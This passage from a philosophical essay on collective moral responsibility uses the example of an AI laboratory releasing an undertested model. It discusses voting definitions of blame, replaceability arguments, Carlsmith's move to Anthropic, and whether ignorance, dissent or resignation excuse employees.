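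Another remedy is to change who controls which decisions. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) describe three factories and three lakes. Each factory has to dump its waste into one of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if two factories use it. Even if the factories act in turn, fish sometimes die when no factory had a sure way to save them. But if one company owns the last two factories, it can always choose the two lakes the first factory didn't use, so it is responsible whenever fish die.

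Mohsen and Naumov also consider procedures that make several people responsible for every harmful outcome, so that they can guard against each other's mistakes. They prove that if control can be divided so that at least two people are responsible for every harm, then this can be done by dividing it between just two people. The same is true with any larger number in place of two. They also give an efficient method for finding such a division.

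The laboratory could easily do this by requiring two managers to approve each release in turn. Both would then be responsible for a bad release, because either could have refused. But this makes it harder to trace responsibility for the opposite mistake, as in the missile example. If an urgent safety fix needed to go out and the first manager refused to approve it, neither manager would be responsible, on this definition, for the failure to release it.

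### How much control blame requires

The definitions disagree even about simple cases.

| Definition | The committee's 4 to 1 vote | The panel whose members all oppose release |
|---|---|---|
| Was a cause and had an option less likely to make her one (Braham and van Hees) | The four who voted yes | All three, if they may vote insincerely |
| Could have voted in a way that was better for avoiding the decision (Duijf and Van De Putte) | The four who voted yes | All three |
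| Had a guaranteed way to prevent the outcome (Naumov and Tao) | Nobody | Nobody |

The difference comes from which votes each definition covers. The NESS test covers only the votes people actually cast. Under the guaranteed-strategy definition, A is responsible only if he could have prevented the release however the others might have voted. No single member can do this when people vote at the same time and the majority decides.

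The guaranteed-strategy definition is far too strict as a theory of blame. Mohsen and Naumov themselves imagine three people who vote by secret ballot on whether to kill a cat, and all three vote to kill it. None of them had a guaranteed way to save the cat, but most people would blame all three. Mohsen and Naumov accept that a test of the kind Duijf and Van De Putte use fits this judgment better. They leave that test out of their own work because it isn't clear how to apply it when people act in turn.

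The results are even stranger when people act in turn. Jiang and Naumov describe two factories that each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, when 15 kilograms is enough to kill all the fish in a river. The first factory dumps its waste and the fish die. Its managers could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, even by keeping their waste out of the river, because the second factory might then have dumped its own. Under the strict definition the managers are not responsible, although their factory's waste alone killed the fish.

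The order of votes can also matter too much. Suppose the laboratory's committee votes aloud, one by one, and the model passes by 3 votes to 2. The three members who vote yes do so for the same reasons whatever the order. If both no votes come first, each of the three can block the release by voting no, so all three are responsible when they vote yes. If the three yes votes come first, nobody ever has a sure way to block it, so nobody is responsible.

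Writers who use the strict definition usually trace it to a principle the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969, that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. But Frankfurt stated the principle to argue against it. He imagined a man who decides to do something wrong, unaware that someone else is ready to force him to do it if he hesitates. The man could not have done otherwise, but he is still to blame because he acted for his own reasons. Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge that Frankfurt gave counterexamples to the principle.

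Even if we keep the principle, someone could have done otherwise even if he could not have guaranteed a different result. A could have voted no, and would then have had no part in the release. That is enough control for him to be blamed, if he also knew about the missing tests and could reasonably have been expected to vote no. Complete control of the result matters for other questions, such as whether one person could have stopped the release alone, or whom the company should put in charge of stopping a future release.

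Naumov and Tao's theorem shows that ordinary committees rarely give any one person complete control, which is often why organisations set them up. It does not show that these committees let everyone escape blame. Naumov and Tao suggest that people who want procedures without gaps or dictators should consider other forms of responsibility.

Definitions that assign responsibility more readily can be too harsh. Duijf and Van De Putte's definition makes every member of the panel responsible for a release that all of them opposed, simply because they did not misreport their opinions. We can use it to show that the members had an option, but we still have to decide whether they should have taken it. Braham and van Hees allow for this by asking whether the alternative was reasonable. If the members could have stopped the release honestly by asking for another vote, we can blame them for not asking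 without deciding whether they should have lied.

### Would blaming the organisation help?

Some gaps in responsibility may remain even after these arguments. The panel may be an example, since its members voted separately and whoever wrote the rule they followed had good reason to trust it. If everyone involved has a proper excuse, we could still blame the laboratory, but it would have to meet List's conditions, which include reasonable access to the relevant information. A defender of group agents can argue that it does, because F's doubt about the tests, G's doubt about the cost of delay and H's doubt about withdrawal were all in the company's files, and the company could have put them together even if no single employee could.

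An individualist will ask who should have arranged for someone to put the information together. If someone had that duty, she is to blame and there is no gap in responsibility. If nobody did, it is hard to see what the company should have done, because it can gather information only through arrangements that people make.

The best answer to the objection that blaming a company only renames the gap in responsibility is that we can ask more of a company than of anyone who works for it. It has more time, money and staff than any employee, so perhaps each of its members can do all we could reasonably ask while the company still does too little. Björnsson's account of shared blame would not cover this case, because nobody in it cared too little. If a company can owe more than all its members together, blaming it does more than rename the gap. But an individualist can reply that "we can ask more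 of the company" only means that its members could do more if someone coordinated them. Unless somebody had a duty to coordinate them, we seem to be asking for more because the result was so bad.

It is also unclear what blaming the company would change. Individualists already accept that courts may fine it and that it should compensate the people it harmed. Erin Miller would object if the blame spread to members who did nothing wrong. A defender of group agents can avoid her objection by blaming only the company, but people will still have to run the missing tests and rewrite the voting rule.

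Pettit warns that if only individuals can be responsible, managers have a reason to set up procedures in which nobody is. Naumov and Tao observe that university administrators seem to like handing unpopular decisions to committees. But a manager who designs a procedure so that nobody will have to answer for its results has done something wrong herself, and we can blame her without blaming the company. When the gap in responsibility is accidental, a fine may be enough to make the company's managers look for it.

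Appealing to group agents would in any case help little with acceleration, because the laboratory and its two rivals are only a diffuse group. If nobody at any of the three companies is to blame for the shorter testing across the industry, a defender of group agents could blame each company for its own part, but not the three together for the industry-wide result.

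## Whether "someone else would have done it" is an excuse

An engineer who helped to build the example laboratory's undertested model may say that refusing would have been pointless, because someone else would have done the work. She could mean that her work was not needed, because any 150 of the 200 engineers could have finished the model. In that case, the result was overdetermined. Or she could mean that the company would have hired someone else to do what she did, which is called *replaceability*.

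Whether someone's work was needed is a separate question from whether someone else would have done it. Suppose only one employee at a company knew how to spread a model's training over thousands of chips. The company needed her work, but she was replaceable if a rival's engineer would otherwise have taken the job within a week. Someone who joins four people pushing a stalled car may be unnecessary even though nobody would have taken her place.

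An outcome is overdetermined because of what other people actually did, whereas a person is replaceable because of what someone else would have done. An engineer whose work was surplus can still be a cause under the NESS test, like each of the four yes-voters. A replaceable engineer is even easier to identify as a cause, because her substitute never did anything. So neither overdetermination nor replaceability shows that an engineer did not contribute. If either is an excuse, it must be because people have little reason to avoid contributing to a result that will happen anyway.

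### Beans, elections and chemical weapons

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Glover (1975) discusses "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that one person's act matters little. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on his paper, he thinks some of these arguments rest on confusing acts that solve only a small part of a problem with acts that have only a small effect on anyone. For example, a person who gives money to famine relief will not end the famine, but she may save someone's life.

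Other arguments rely on counting a tiny effect as no effect. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 baked beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would miss a single bean, but together the bandits take all 10,000, and each leaves with one plate's worth. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, applying what he calls the principle of divisibility.

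The principle does not cover results with a sharp threshold. In an election, a vote beyond the number needed to win does not do even a small amount of good, because it does not change the result. Likewise, a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons may make no difference if another scientist would have taken it.

Glover defends the consequentialist view that only an act's effects matter, so he accepts that doing what someone else would have done is not wrong if it really makes no difference. But he warns that people often overlook some effects. For example, a political party that loses a few votes may start to look hopeless and then lose many more. Glover also wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Even if a company immediately replaces an engineer who refuses, her refusal might make it easier for a colleague to refuse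 next month.

### Parfit's rescuers and gunmen

The philosopher Derek Parfit took up these arguments in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics. One mistake is the share-of-the-total view, under which two people who together save 100 lives have saved 50 each, as Carter explains in *Dilemmas*.

Parfit tests the share-of-the-total view with a rescue. Four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own, and a fifth person would then take her place on the platform. The view implies that she should stay, because her share of the miners saved would be 25, which is more than ten. But she should go, because the fifth person can replace her on the platform, while the ten will die without her.

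People choosing where to help can therefore reasonably consider whether someone else would do the same work. It is harder to say whether replaceability matters in the same way when people do harm. Parfit imagined two men who shoot him at the same moment, each firing a bullet that would have killed him on its own. Neither man made things worse for him, since he would have died anyway. In 1984 Parfit thought that each man acted wrongly because they killed him together, and that we should not ignore the effects of what people do together.

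Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, he argued that the two men together may have acted wrongly, judged by the actual effects, although neither did so individually (Parfit, 1988). He thought blame was a separate matter that depends on what each man intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder, and neither is less to blame than a successful murderer. (Parfit did not believe anyone deserves blame in the full sense, so his claim was about what blame would depend on if anyone did deserve it.) If the men agreed beforehand to shoot, each is to blame for making the agreement, because it made the other likely to shoot.

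The case is difficult when each man expects the other to shoot but they have agreed on nothing. Parfit argues that if there is any chance that the other will hold back, each should hold back too, since this can do no harm and may save a life. If there is no such chance, whether a man is to blame depends on why he fired. When holding back costs money, it may be a pointless expense, as when a driver repairs her exhaust in a city full of polluters.

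At the laboratory, this distinction separates the committee from the engineers. A would have lost little by voting no, so even a small chance that two others would also vote no gave him a reason to do so. An engineer who would lose her salary by refusing needs a better chance of success to have a reason to refuse.

### Kagan's chickens

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that we should ask what difference an act can be expected to make, not what difference it turns out to make. His main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose the butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. The shopper's purchase then has a 24 in 25 chance of making no difference and a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens. On average it adds one chicken to the butcher's orders, just as it would if he replaced each bird as he sold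 it.

Suppose that *n* similar acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, and that one of them triggers all the harm. If each act is equally likely to be the trigger, the expected net harm of each is *B*/*n* − *g*/*n*. This is above zero whenever the acts together do more harm than good.

Kagan then corrects the suggestion that the 25th buyer is special. If 67 people buy chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. A purchase affects the order only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, in which case every purchase that day affects it. A shopper who has no idea what the total will be still has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting the order.

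The argument fails if she does know the total. Kagan imagines that someone phones her with proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. She then knows that her purchase will not affect any chicken, and Kagan accepts that no one can object to it on the basis of its effects.

Kagan also considers acts whose effects seem too small to feel. A thousand people each control a switch that slightly increases the current in a torture machine, and the victim supposedly can't tell when any one of them turns a switch on. Kagan argues that this is impossible. The victim says he feels no pain when every switch is off and says he is in pain when all of them are on. If the switches are turned on one at a time, his answer has to change at some point, so at least one switch makes a difference he can feel.

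### Budolfson's T-shirts

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) objects that people often know more about their situation than Kagan assumes. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour buys the rest cheaply and burns them in his stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month.

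A single sale could therefore lead to 5,000 extra shirts. The expected effect of a purchase would be one shirt only if the customer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being among exactly 18,001 buyers. Given Richard's sales record, her chance is far smaller, so the expected effect of her purchase is close to zero.

The unsold shirts are an example of *slack*, spare capacity that absorbs small changes. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have a lot of slack. Supermarkets and wholesalers always fail to sell some meat in time, and ranchers who lease government land tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow. The reliability of the slack matters more than its size. He compares a shopper with a voter in a large election where one candidate has a clear lead.

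Budolfson is right that we can't infer a 1 in *n* chance just because there is a threshold. How much this helps a particular shopper depends on the facts. A supermarket that always throws away a tenth of its meat will probably order less if it keeps selling less, so this slack may delay an effect without removing it.

### When every fortieth refusal counts

Suppose that engineers at the laboratory can refuse to continue until someone runs the missing tests. Management ignores individual refusals, but adds 20 days of testing for every 40 engineers who refuse. If all 200 engineers refuse, they get 100 extra days, an average of half a day each.

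An engineer with 199 colleagues is deciding whether to refuse. Her refusal makes a difference only if it brings the total number of refusals to a multiple of 40. Its expected effect depends on what she has reason to believe her colleagues will do.

| Her belief about how many colleagues will refuse | Chance that her refusal makes a difference | Expected extra testing |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 199, all equally likely | 5 in 200, or 1 in 40 | 0.5 days |
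| Between 5 and 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A 98% chance of between 5 and 15, and a 2% chance that it could be any number from 0 to 199 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.01 days |
| Any number from 35 to 44, all equally likely | 1 in 10 | 2 days |

With the first belief, Kagan's argument works perfectly, because the 1 in 40 chance gives her refusal an expected effect of half a day, the full average. With the second, she knows that there will be at most 16 refusals, including her own, and that management can ignore them all. This is slack in Budolfson's sense. If she is slightly unsure about it, the expected effect of her refusal is still only about a quarter of an hour. But knowledge can also strengthen the reason to refuse, since an engineer who knows that the total will be close to 40 can expect four times the average effect.

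The table leaves out any influence her refusal might have on others. If colleagues would join her once they heard about it, she could start the kind of spiral that Glover describes. An engineer who wants to know whether refusing is worthwhile should therefore ask her colleagues what they would do, though asking may influence what they decide.

### A post empty for 60 days

The calculation for replaceability is different. Suppose one of a company's 200 engineers resigns and the company takes 60 days to find someone equally good. It loses 60 days of one person's work, which 200 engineers can do in 60/200 = 0.3 days, or about seven hours. If the work divides evenly, her resignation delays the release by at most that long. The delay may be shorter if her colleagues work late or the company had more engineers than it needed.

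But work does not always divide evenly. If everyone else has to wait for what she was doing and nobody can cover for her, the whole project may stop for 60 days. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of this, the expected delay is 5% of 60 days plus 95% of 0.3 days, or about 3.3 days. Nearly all of that delay comes from the unlikely case, so an engineer who only divides by the number of staff may seriously underestimate her importance.

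Her substitute also has to come from somewhere, so hiring him can make a difference elsewhere even if he replaces her perfectly at the laboratory. If the company hires him from a rival, the rival has a vacancy. If it hires him from a hospital's computing department, the AI industry has as many engineers as before and the hospital has one fewer.

A delay is also not always good for safety. If the person who resigned had been running safety tests, the committee might release the model on the same day with even fewer tests complete. Her successor may also be more or less careful than she was, which could matter more than the 60 days.

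### Helping without making a difference

If Budolfson is right, many people have an expected effect close to zero. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that they may still have a reason to act, because an act can help bring about a result even if it makes no difference. In one of her examples, which comes from Parfit, ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst, and ten thousand people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man one ten-thousandth of a pint, apparently too little to make him feel better. It still seems that someone who adds her pint could be helping.

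Not every contribution helps. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, describes two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Two passers-by have $5 and $10, together enough for three bars, and a third has only a quarter. The quarter would add to the money in the machine, but it could not buy any more food or help in any other way.

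Nefsky also distinguishes open cases, in which the result still depends on what people do, from closed ones, in which something has already settled it. The water cart is an open case if nobody knows how many people will contribute, but a closed one if a machine will top up the cart whatever they do. Nefsky thinks people have more or stronger reasons to contribute in the open case.

When an engineer joins a strike that may or may not succeed, the case is open. But if the company can immediately replace anyone who leaves with someone just as good, resigning is like adding water to a cart that a machine will fill anyway. Nefsky treats this as a separate problem. She uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist considering a job in weapons research. If he declines, someone with fewer scruples will take it. So if George has a reason to decline, it can't be that declining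 would help prevent the weapons.

She also argues that Kutz's idea of doing one's part doesn't solve the water cart problem. If a pint of water would be useless, it is hard to see why adding it counts as doing one's part in relieving thirst. If expressing support is enough, people could hold up a banner instead and keep their water. This is a good objection to treating participation as a reason to help, but a weaker one to Kutz's claim about blame, since we can blame someone for joining a harmful project without showing that staying out would have made a difference.

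In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives problematic results in some cases, so there may never be a reason to help when helping makes no difference. Even if there is one, he thinks it cannot be the reason Nefsky identifies. It is hard to see why someone who cares only about the men's thirst should make a contribution that leaves them exactly as thirsty. If the contribution might relieve their thirst, Kagan's calculation already gives that person a reason to make it.

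### From reasons to blame

These arguments are mostly about what people have reason to do, whereas an excuse has to show that we should not blame someone for what she did. Suppose a client hires a killer and has a second one ready in case the first declines. The victim will die either way, but hardly anyone would excuse the first killer for that reason, or the snipers in Braham and van Hees's example.

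Replaceability is a better excuse when the only objection to an act is that it contributes to a bad result. Training an AI model is not wrong in itself, and the engineers' work is objectionable mainly because of the early release. If one engineer had quit and an equally able one had done the same work, the public would have been no safer. That is a good reason not to demand that she give up her salary, and so not to blame her for staying. But it does not excuse her for failing to do something easier than quitting, such as asking why the tests were missing.

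The committee members can't use this argument in the same way. Their job was to stop models that were not ready. If one of them voted yes because any replacement would also have voted yes, she neglected the main duty of her position.

The excuse also becomes less convincing when many people could use it. Suppose 30 engineers would accept a particular job. Any of them could take it and say that 29 others were waiting, but if all 30 had declined, the post would have stayed empty. Each is replaceable only because the others are willing, so as a group they are much like the four yes-voters, who together could have stopped the release. On Björnsson's account, the engineers may share the blame if they are all willing because none cares enough about the danger.

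### Experiments on shared decisions

In 2020 the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech published an experiment testing whether people behave differently when their own decision is less likely to matter. Participants could receive money by agreeing to the killing of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and eight mice died if even one member agreed. People in the groups were more likely to agree, and a main reason was what they believed about the chance that their own decision would change the outcome.

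In a group, refusing saves the eight mice only if all seven other members refuse too. If each of them were as likely to refuse as to agree, the chance of this would be 1 in 128. A refusal would then save an average of 8/128, or one sixteenth, of a mouse, while someone deciding alone would save a whole mouse by refusing.

Björn Bartling and Yağız Özdemir tested the replacement excuse in a 2023 study. Participants could take a selfish action, and in some versions another person could take it if they declined. People did not use the excuse when a social norm classed the action as immoral, but without such a norm they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. If the same is true at AI companies, engineers may be more willing to use the excuse while their profession has no settled view about releasing models before all the tests are done.

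In an earlier study of blame, published in 2015, Bartling, Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy had participants vote one after another on how to divide money between themselves and recipients who had no vote. The recipients could then punish individual voters financially. When the result was unpopular, they punished pivotal voters significantly more than other voters. Some voters also seemed to vote strategically so that someone later in the order would have to cast the deciding vote.

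These experiments are evidence about how people behave and whom they punish, at least in a laboratory, but they can't establish who is blameworthy. Suppose the release committee had voted in turn, starting with A, B and C, who all voted yes. C's vote would have settled the matter, and outsiders might have been angriest with C, although A and B had done the same thing for the same reasons. We would still have to decide whether it was fair to be angrier with C. Similarly, the experiments don't show whether people in groups agree more readily to kill mice because they have a good excuse or because they welcome a bad one.

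### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced a real choice of this kind. In November 2025 he explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker where he had studied the risks of advanced AI, to join Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. There he would help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave. He wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

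Carlsmith nonetheless thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He prefers the AI industry as it is to the same industry without Anthropic. He argues that leading AI companies are unusually well placed to do useful things such as studying dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, sharing the results and supporting good regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He weighs this against the company's part in intensifying competition, speeding up AI development and making it riskier.

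It is hard to compare today's industry with one without Anthropic, because nobody can observe the second. Carlsmith points out that the comparison has to include what the company's staff would be doing instead. If many of them would be doing safety research at universities or for governments, an industry without Anthropic looks better. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would cost it a lot of money. Even if the comparison favours the company as a whole, it does not justify everything the company does, and would not excuse releasing a model too early.

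Carlsmith does not rest his decision on the comparison. He says Anthropic's overall effect does not settle whether he should work there, provided his own work would do more good than harm. Suppose a company would do 100 units of harm without a certain employee and does 95 with her. The company is still harmful, but she has made it less so. Likewise, a careless employee can make a beneficial company worse.

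In a footnote on the ethics, he writes that, to a first approximation, a person who joins an organisation strengthens whatever it is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. The good that a particular person does there can outweigh this, but we have to judge each case separately and allow for bias. Even if the good outweighs the harm, taking part may still be wrong. It may also matter that people in similar positions are likely to reason the same way, so each is in effect choosing a policy for all of them.

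Carlsmith does not try to settle these questions. He has a fairly strong intuition that some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to work there. If the intuition is reliable, a company's harmfulness does not by itself show that nobody should work for it. This conclusion is modest enough to be plausible, but a person's intuitions about friends and colleagues are weak evidence that he should join them.

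He thinks his background makes him especially suited to the job, so he is not using the replacement excuse. Someone who says she makes no difference at her company can't also claim to make it safer, unless she means that a substitute would do the same work less responsibly. Whether a company can justify its work by saying its rivals would race ahead anyway is a separate matter.

### The call to quit

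*Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal, urges employees of companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta to resign at once, and calls it immoral and undemocratic to go on making AI more capable. One reader who disagreed put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50%, but expected anyone who resigned to be replaced by someone almost as good at the research who cared far less about the danger. The reader concluded that concerned employees should stay until many of them could press their managers to pause.

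This may be right about some employees. But an engineer who spends her days making models more capable may have little opportunity to make them safer. She would also have to stay willing to object through years of good pay and friendly colleagues.

The author then proposed a strike and a union. Replaceability matters less when many engineers refuse together. The reader thought that strikers would lose their jobs now, but that a strike might achieve something in a year or two. The author replied that this might be too late, and that companies would not want the bad publicity of firing well-known researchers. The reader liked the idea of a union but worried that it might put salaries ahead of preventing extinction.

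Carlsmith's critics have focused on his incentives. Anthropic pays its employees partly with a stake in the company, so a decision that favours safety over profit could cost him a lot of money. Carlsmith agrees that this can bias people. He planned to accept the stake for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security, and to reconsider later. He also agrees that too many safety researchers may be gathering at one company, and accepts that he is adding to the problem.

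Others suspect that people worried about AI tend to find similar justifications for joining the companies that worry them. This is a reason to test the justifications against the views of people with nothing to gain, though it does not show that the justifications are wrong.

Carlsmith discusses and supports work to oppose the AI companies from outside, such as working towards an international treaty to restrain them, though one critic complains that he overlooks this option. But he thinks that people also need to learn how to make AI safe, and he is not convinced that outsiders are generally better placed to bring about restraint. He admits that he might do more valuable work elsewhere, and says that much of his uncertainty about the move comes from this.

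The critic's point is harder for employees who rely on replaceability. If someone else would do an engineer's job just as well, she does little harm by staying, but the company also loses little if she leaves. She is like Parfit's rescuer on the platform, who should leave if there are people elsewhere whom only she will save.

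## Whether ignorance, dissent or resignation excuses a member

An engineer at the example laboratory who can't say that someone else would have done her work may have another excuse. She may not have known that a third of the safety tests were missing, or she may have known and objected, or she may have resigned. These are often good excuses, but people can also avoid learning something so they can later say they didn't know, or object only to have the objection on record.

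### Rosen's trespasser

Whether ignorance excuses someone usually depends on how she came to be ignorant. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) imagines Ed, who strays onto private land while walking through the woods. Ed is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly missed clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and still missed them. Rosen requires only ordinary prudence, so Ed didn't have to look up the property lines at the municipal office before he set out.

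How easily Ed could have found out doesn't matter either. Suppose that, unknown to him, his backpack contains a map of the property lines. He only has to open the backpack to find it, but he has no reason to look. An expert who takes on a high-stakes decision because of her special competence, however, may be at fault for not knowing something that was extremely hard to discover. The laboratory's committee therefore has to find out much more than its engineers do.

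Rosen's *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) argues that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for the ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains how this principle leads to a regress. Suppose an engineer didn't know about the missing tests because she hadn't opened a summary that the safety team sent round. She is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for not opening it. If she knew she ought to read it and didn't bother, the regress ends there. But if she took it for a routine message, she ignored it without knowing that this was wrong, and we have to ask whether she is to blame for that mistake. She is blameless unless we eventually find a moment when she knowingly did something she thought she should not do.

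Moments like that may be rare, so the argument may excuse many people. Rosen applies it to ignorance of right and wrong as well as ignorance of facts. He thinks a slaveholder in ancient Sumer was probably not to blame, because nobody there had ever questioned slavery and it would have taken a moral genius to see that it was wrong. Similarly, if A thought carefully about the release and sincerely concluded that it was right, then on Rosen's view he would be blameless, even though he knew about the missing tests.

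### Caring enough to ask

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, distinguishes not knowing from being mistaken. Alice spoons a powder into Bob's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. She doesn't know that it is cyanide, but she is plainly to blame for poisoning him, and Rosen later agreed about such cases. An engineer who suspects that tests are missing and carries on is in the same position. At best, ignorance excuses someone whose false belief, if true, would have made her act permissible.

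Other critics blame people for the faults that keep them ignorant. William FitzPatrick describes Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. Potter never knowingly neglected to examine his views, but he was too arrogant or lazy to take criticism seriously, and FitzPatrick thinks this is enough to blame him. Neil Levy replies that the criticisms seem worthless to Potter, so he can see no reason to think harder, and it is unreasonable to expect him to.

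Harman blames people like Potter on different grounds. She thinks someone can study a moral question diligently, listen to his critics and still reach a terrible conclusion, as some executives do. She proposes that such people are to blame if their belief reflects too little concern for what matters morally, though she accepts that some of them were unlucky in their upbringing. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, calls the two sides volitionism, on which blame requires that a person was aware she had to inform herself better, and attributionism, on which it requires only a lack of moral concern.

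Lack of concern doesn't explain every case either. In an example from the philosopher George Sher, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. An unexpected dispute there keeps her for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses. She cares about the dog and never decided to take a risk, but many people would still blame her because she could and should have remembered.

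When a member of an organisation pleads ignorance, the most useful question seems to be whether someone in the same job who cared properly about the public would have found out. We rarely ask whether a negligent surgeon once knowingly decided to be negligent, and it would be strange to ask this about a committee member. But Rosen is right to require only ordinary prudence, adjusted for the job.

Suppose A voted yes, sincerely believing it was right, because he had good but misleading evidence that a rival was about to release something far more dangerous. His moral conclusion then rests on a factual mistake, and Harman agrees that such a mistake can excuse him if it is blameless. If A had the facts right but gave the public's safety hardly any weight, his sincerity does not excuse him.

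### Knowledge split between departments

Organisations divide up knowledge because nobody can know everything, so the way a company is organised can keep its employees ignorant even if nobody tries to mislead them. Hormio, in *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting*, imagines a company that switches to a new toaster manufacturer shortly before its busiest season. The new factory rushes and leaves some wires loose. Sharon, who sells the toasters, and Violet, who buys them for a chain of shops, don't know about this, and a customer's house catches fire.

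It is harder to judge whether ignorance excuses members when they hold back what they know. De Haan (2021), in *Collective culpable ignorance*, describes two scientists, John and Eve, at a think tank that watches for epidemics. John has proved that a virus becomes deadly under certain conditions, and Eve that those conditions are about to arise in a particular place. Anyone who knew both results could infer that an outbreak was coming. Members are supposed to share their research in confidence, but John and Eve each keep quiet for fear that a colleague will steal the idea, and hundreds of people die.

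De Haan thinks John and Eve are each to blame for breaking a *duty of exchange*, a duty to share information that others may need for something morally important. But he thinks neither is individually to blame for not knowing about the outbreak, because neither could have worked it out without the other's result. Together they have no excuse, since they could easily have compared their results. De Haan concludes that they are to blame only together for their ignorance and for the deaths, although the pair is not a group agent.

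This is close to Björnsson's account of the three adults on the beach, and an individualist can accept it, though she may not need to. John could not have worked out the danger without Eve's result, but Eve could have worked it out if he had shared his. The two results stayed apart only because both scientists kept quiet. On the NESS test, John's silence was therefore a cause of their ignorance, and he could easily have avoided this by speaking up. De Haan points out that Eve might still have missed the inference, but John can be to blame for withholding what she needed even so. He did not foresee this outbreak, but he knew that members shared their work so that they would notice such dangers. It therefore seems fair to blame him individually for some of what followed.

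The laboratory could have a similar problem. Suppose the engineers who trained the model knew that it became erratic during tasks lasting several hours, while the safety team knew that none of the completed tests had lasted more than one hour. Neither fact is alarming without the other. Schwenkenbecher (2022) argues in *How We Fail to Know* that our duties to know concern what others know as well as what we know ourselves. An engineer who noticed the erratic behaviour should have told the safety team, even if she didn't know what tests they had run. If she reported it to a manager who failed to pass it on, the manager is to blame. If nobody had reason to think the two teams needed to talk, their ignorance is probably innocent.

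### Taking care not to know

Some people are ignorant on purpose. *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) concerned a company that copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately acts to avoid learning it, and that the law can treat him as if he knew.

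Even on Rosen's theory, someone like this can be blameworthy, as long as he realised that he ought to find out. A committee member who tells the safety team not to put its worries in writing is a similar case. Blame is harder to justify when the avoidance has become a habit, because people may no longer notice that they skip certain meetings or never ask a particular colleague how the tests are going. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson 2022) describes wilful ignorance as a common pattern in organisations where people fail to act on knowledge they could easily use.

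The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued that people who benefit from a practice often don't want to see what is wrong with it, and unknowingly avoid whatever might show them. Rosen's theory would excuse many of them, which counts against it, because people would escape blame by deceiving themselves well. An engineer whose shares will be worth more if the model comes out early has a reason not to ask about the tests, so we should look more closely at her claim that she never thought about them.

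### Objecting

E's no vote clears her of blame for the release itself. But she stayed on the committee afterwards, knowing about the missing tests. She could have told the board, asked for another vote or insisted on a date for the remaining tests, and she may be to blame if she did nothing, though nobody could demand that she do everything Erin Miller's Heroic did.

An internal memo changes the position of both its reader and its writer. A director who receives a clear warning can no longer say that she didn't know. Whether the writer is also excused depends on whether he had reason to expect the memo to reach someone who could act. Someone who files a note where nobody will look has mainly protected himself, whereas the engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* took their objection to the managers who were deciding.

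Regular dissent can also become part of how an organisation works. James C. Thomson, who had worked on East Asia policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, described this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). When the senior official George Ball expressed doubts about the war, his colleagues made him their in-house devil's advocate, heard him out and carried on. Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given the opposing case a fair hearing. E could end up like Ball if she votes no every time and her colleagues cite her vote as evidence that they considered the risks. She would not be to blame for how they use it, but she would have less reason to think another no vote is all she owes.

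Public criticism can achieve more than a memo, but it usually does more harm to the critic. The prospect of serious harm can excuse a person from taking a particular step, but not from taking safer ones. An engineer who would lose his visa if he spoke to a newspaper is not to blame for avoiding reporters, but he could still ask about the tests at a team meeting. If his managers created the danger to keep people quiet, they are to blame for the resulting silence.

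### Leaving

Someone who resigns stops contributing, but cannot take back what she has already contributed. If one of the 200 engineers left the day after the vote, the company would still release a model she had helped to build. Resigning excuses her only from what the company does later, and only partly if it keeps using her work in ways she expected.

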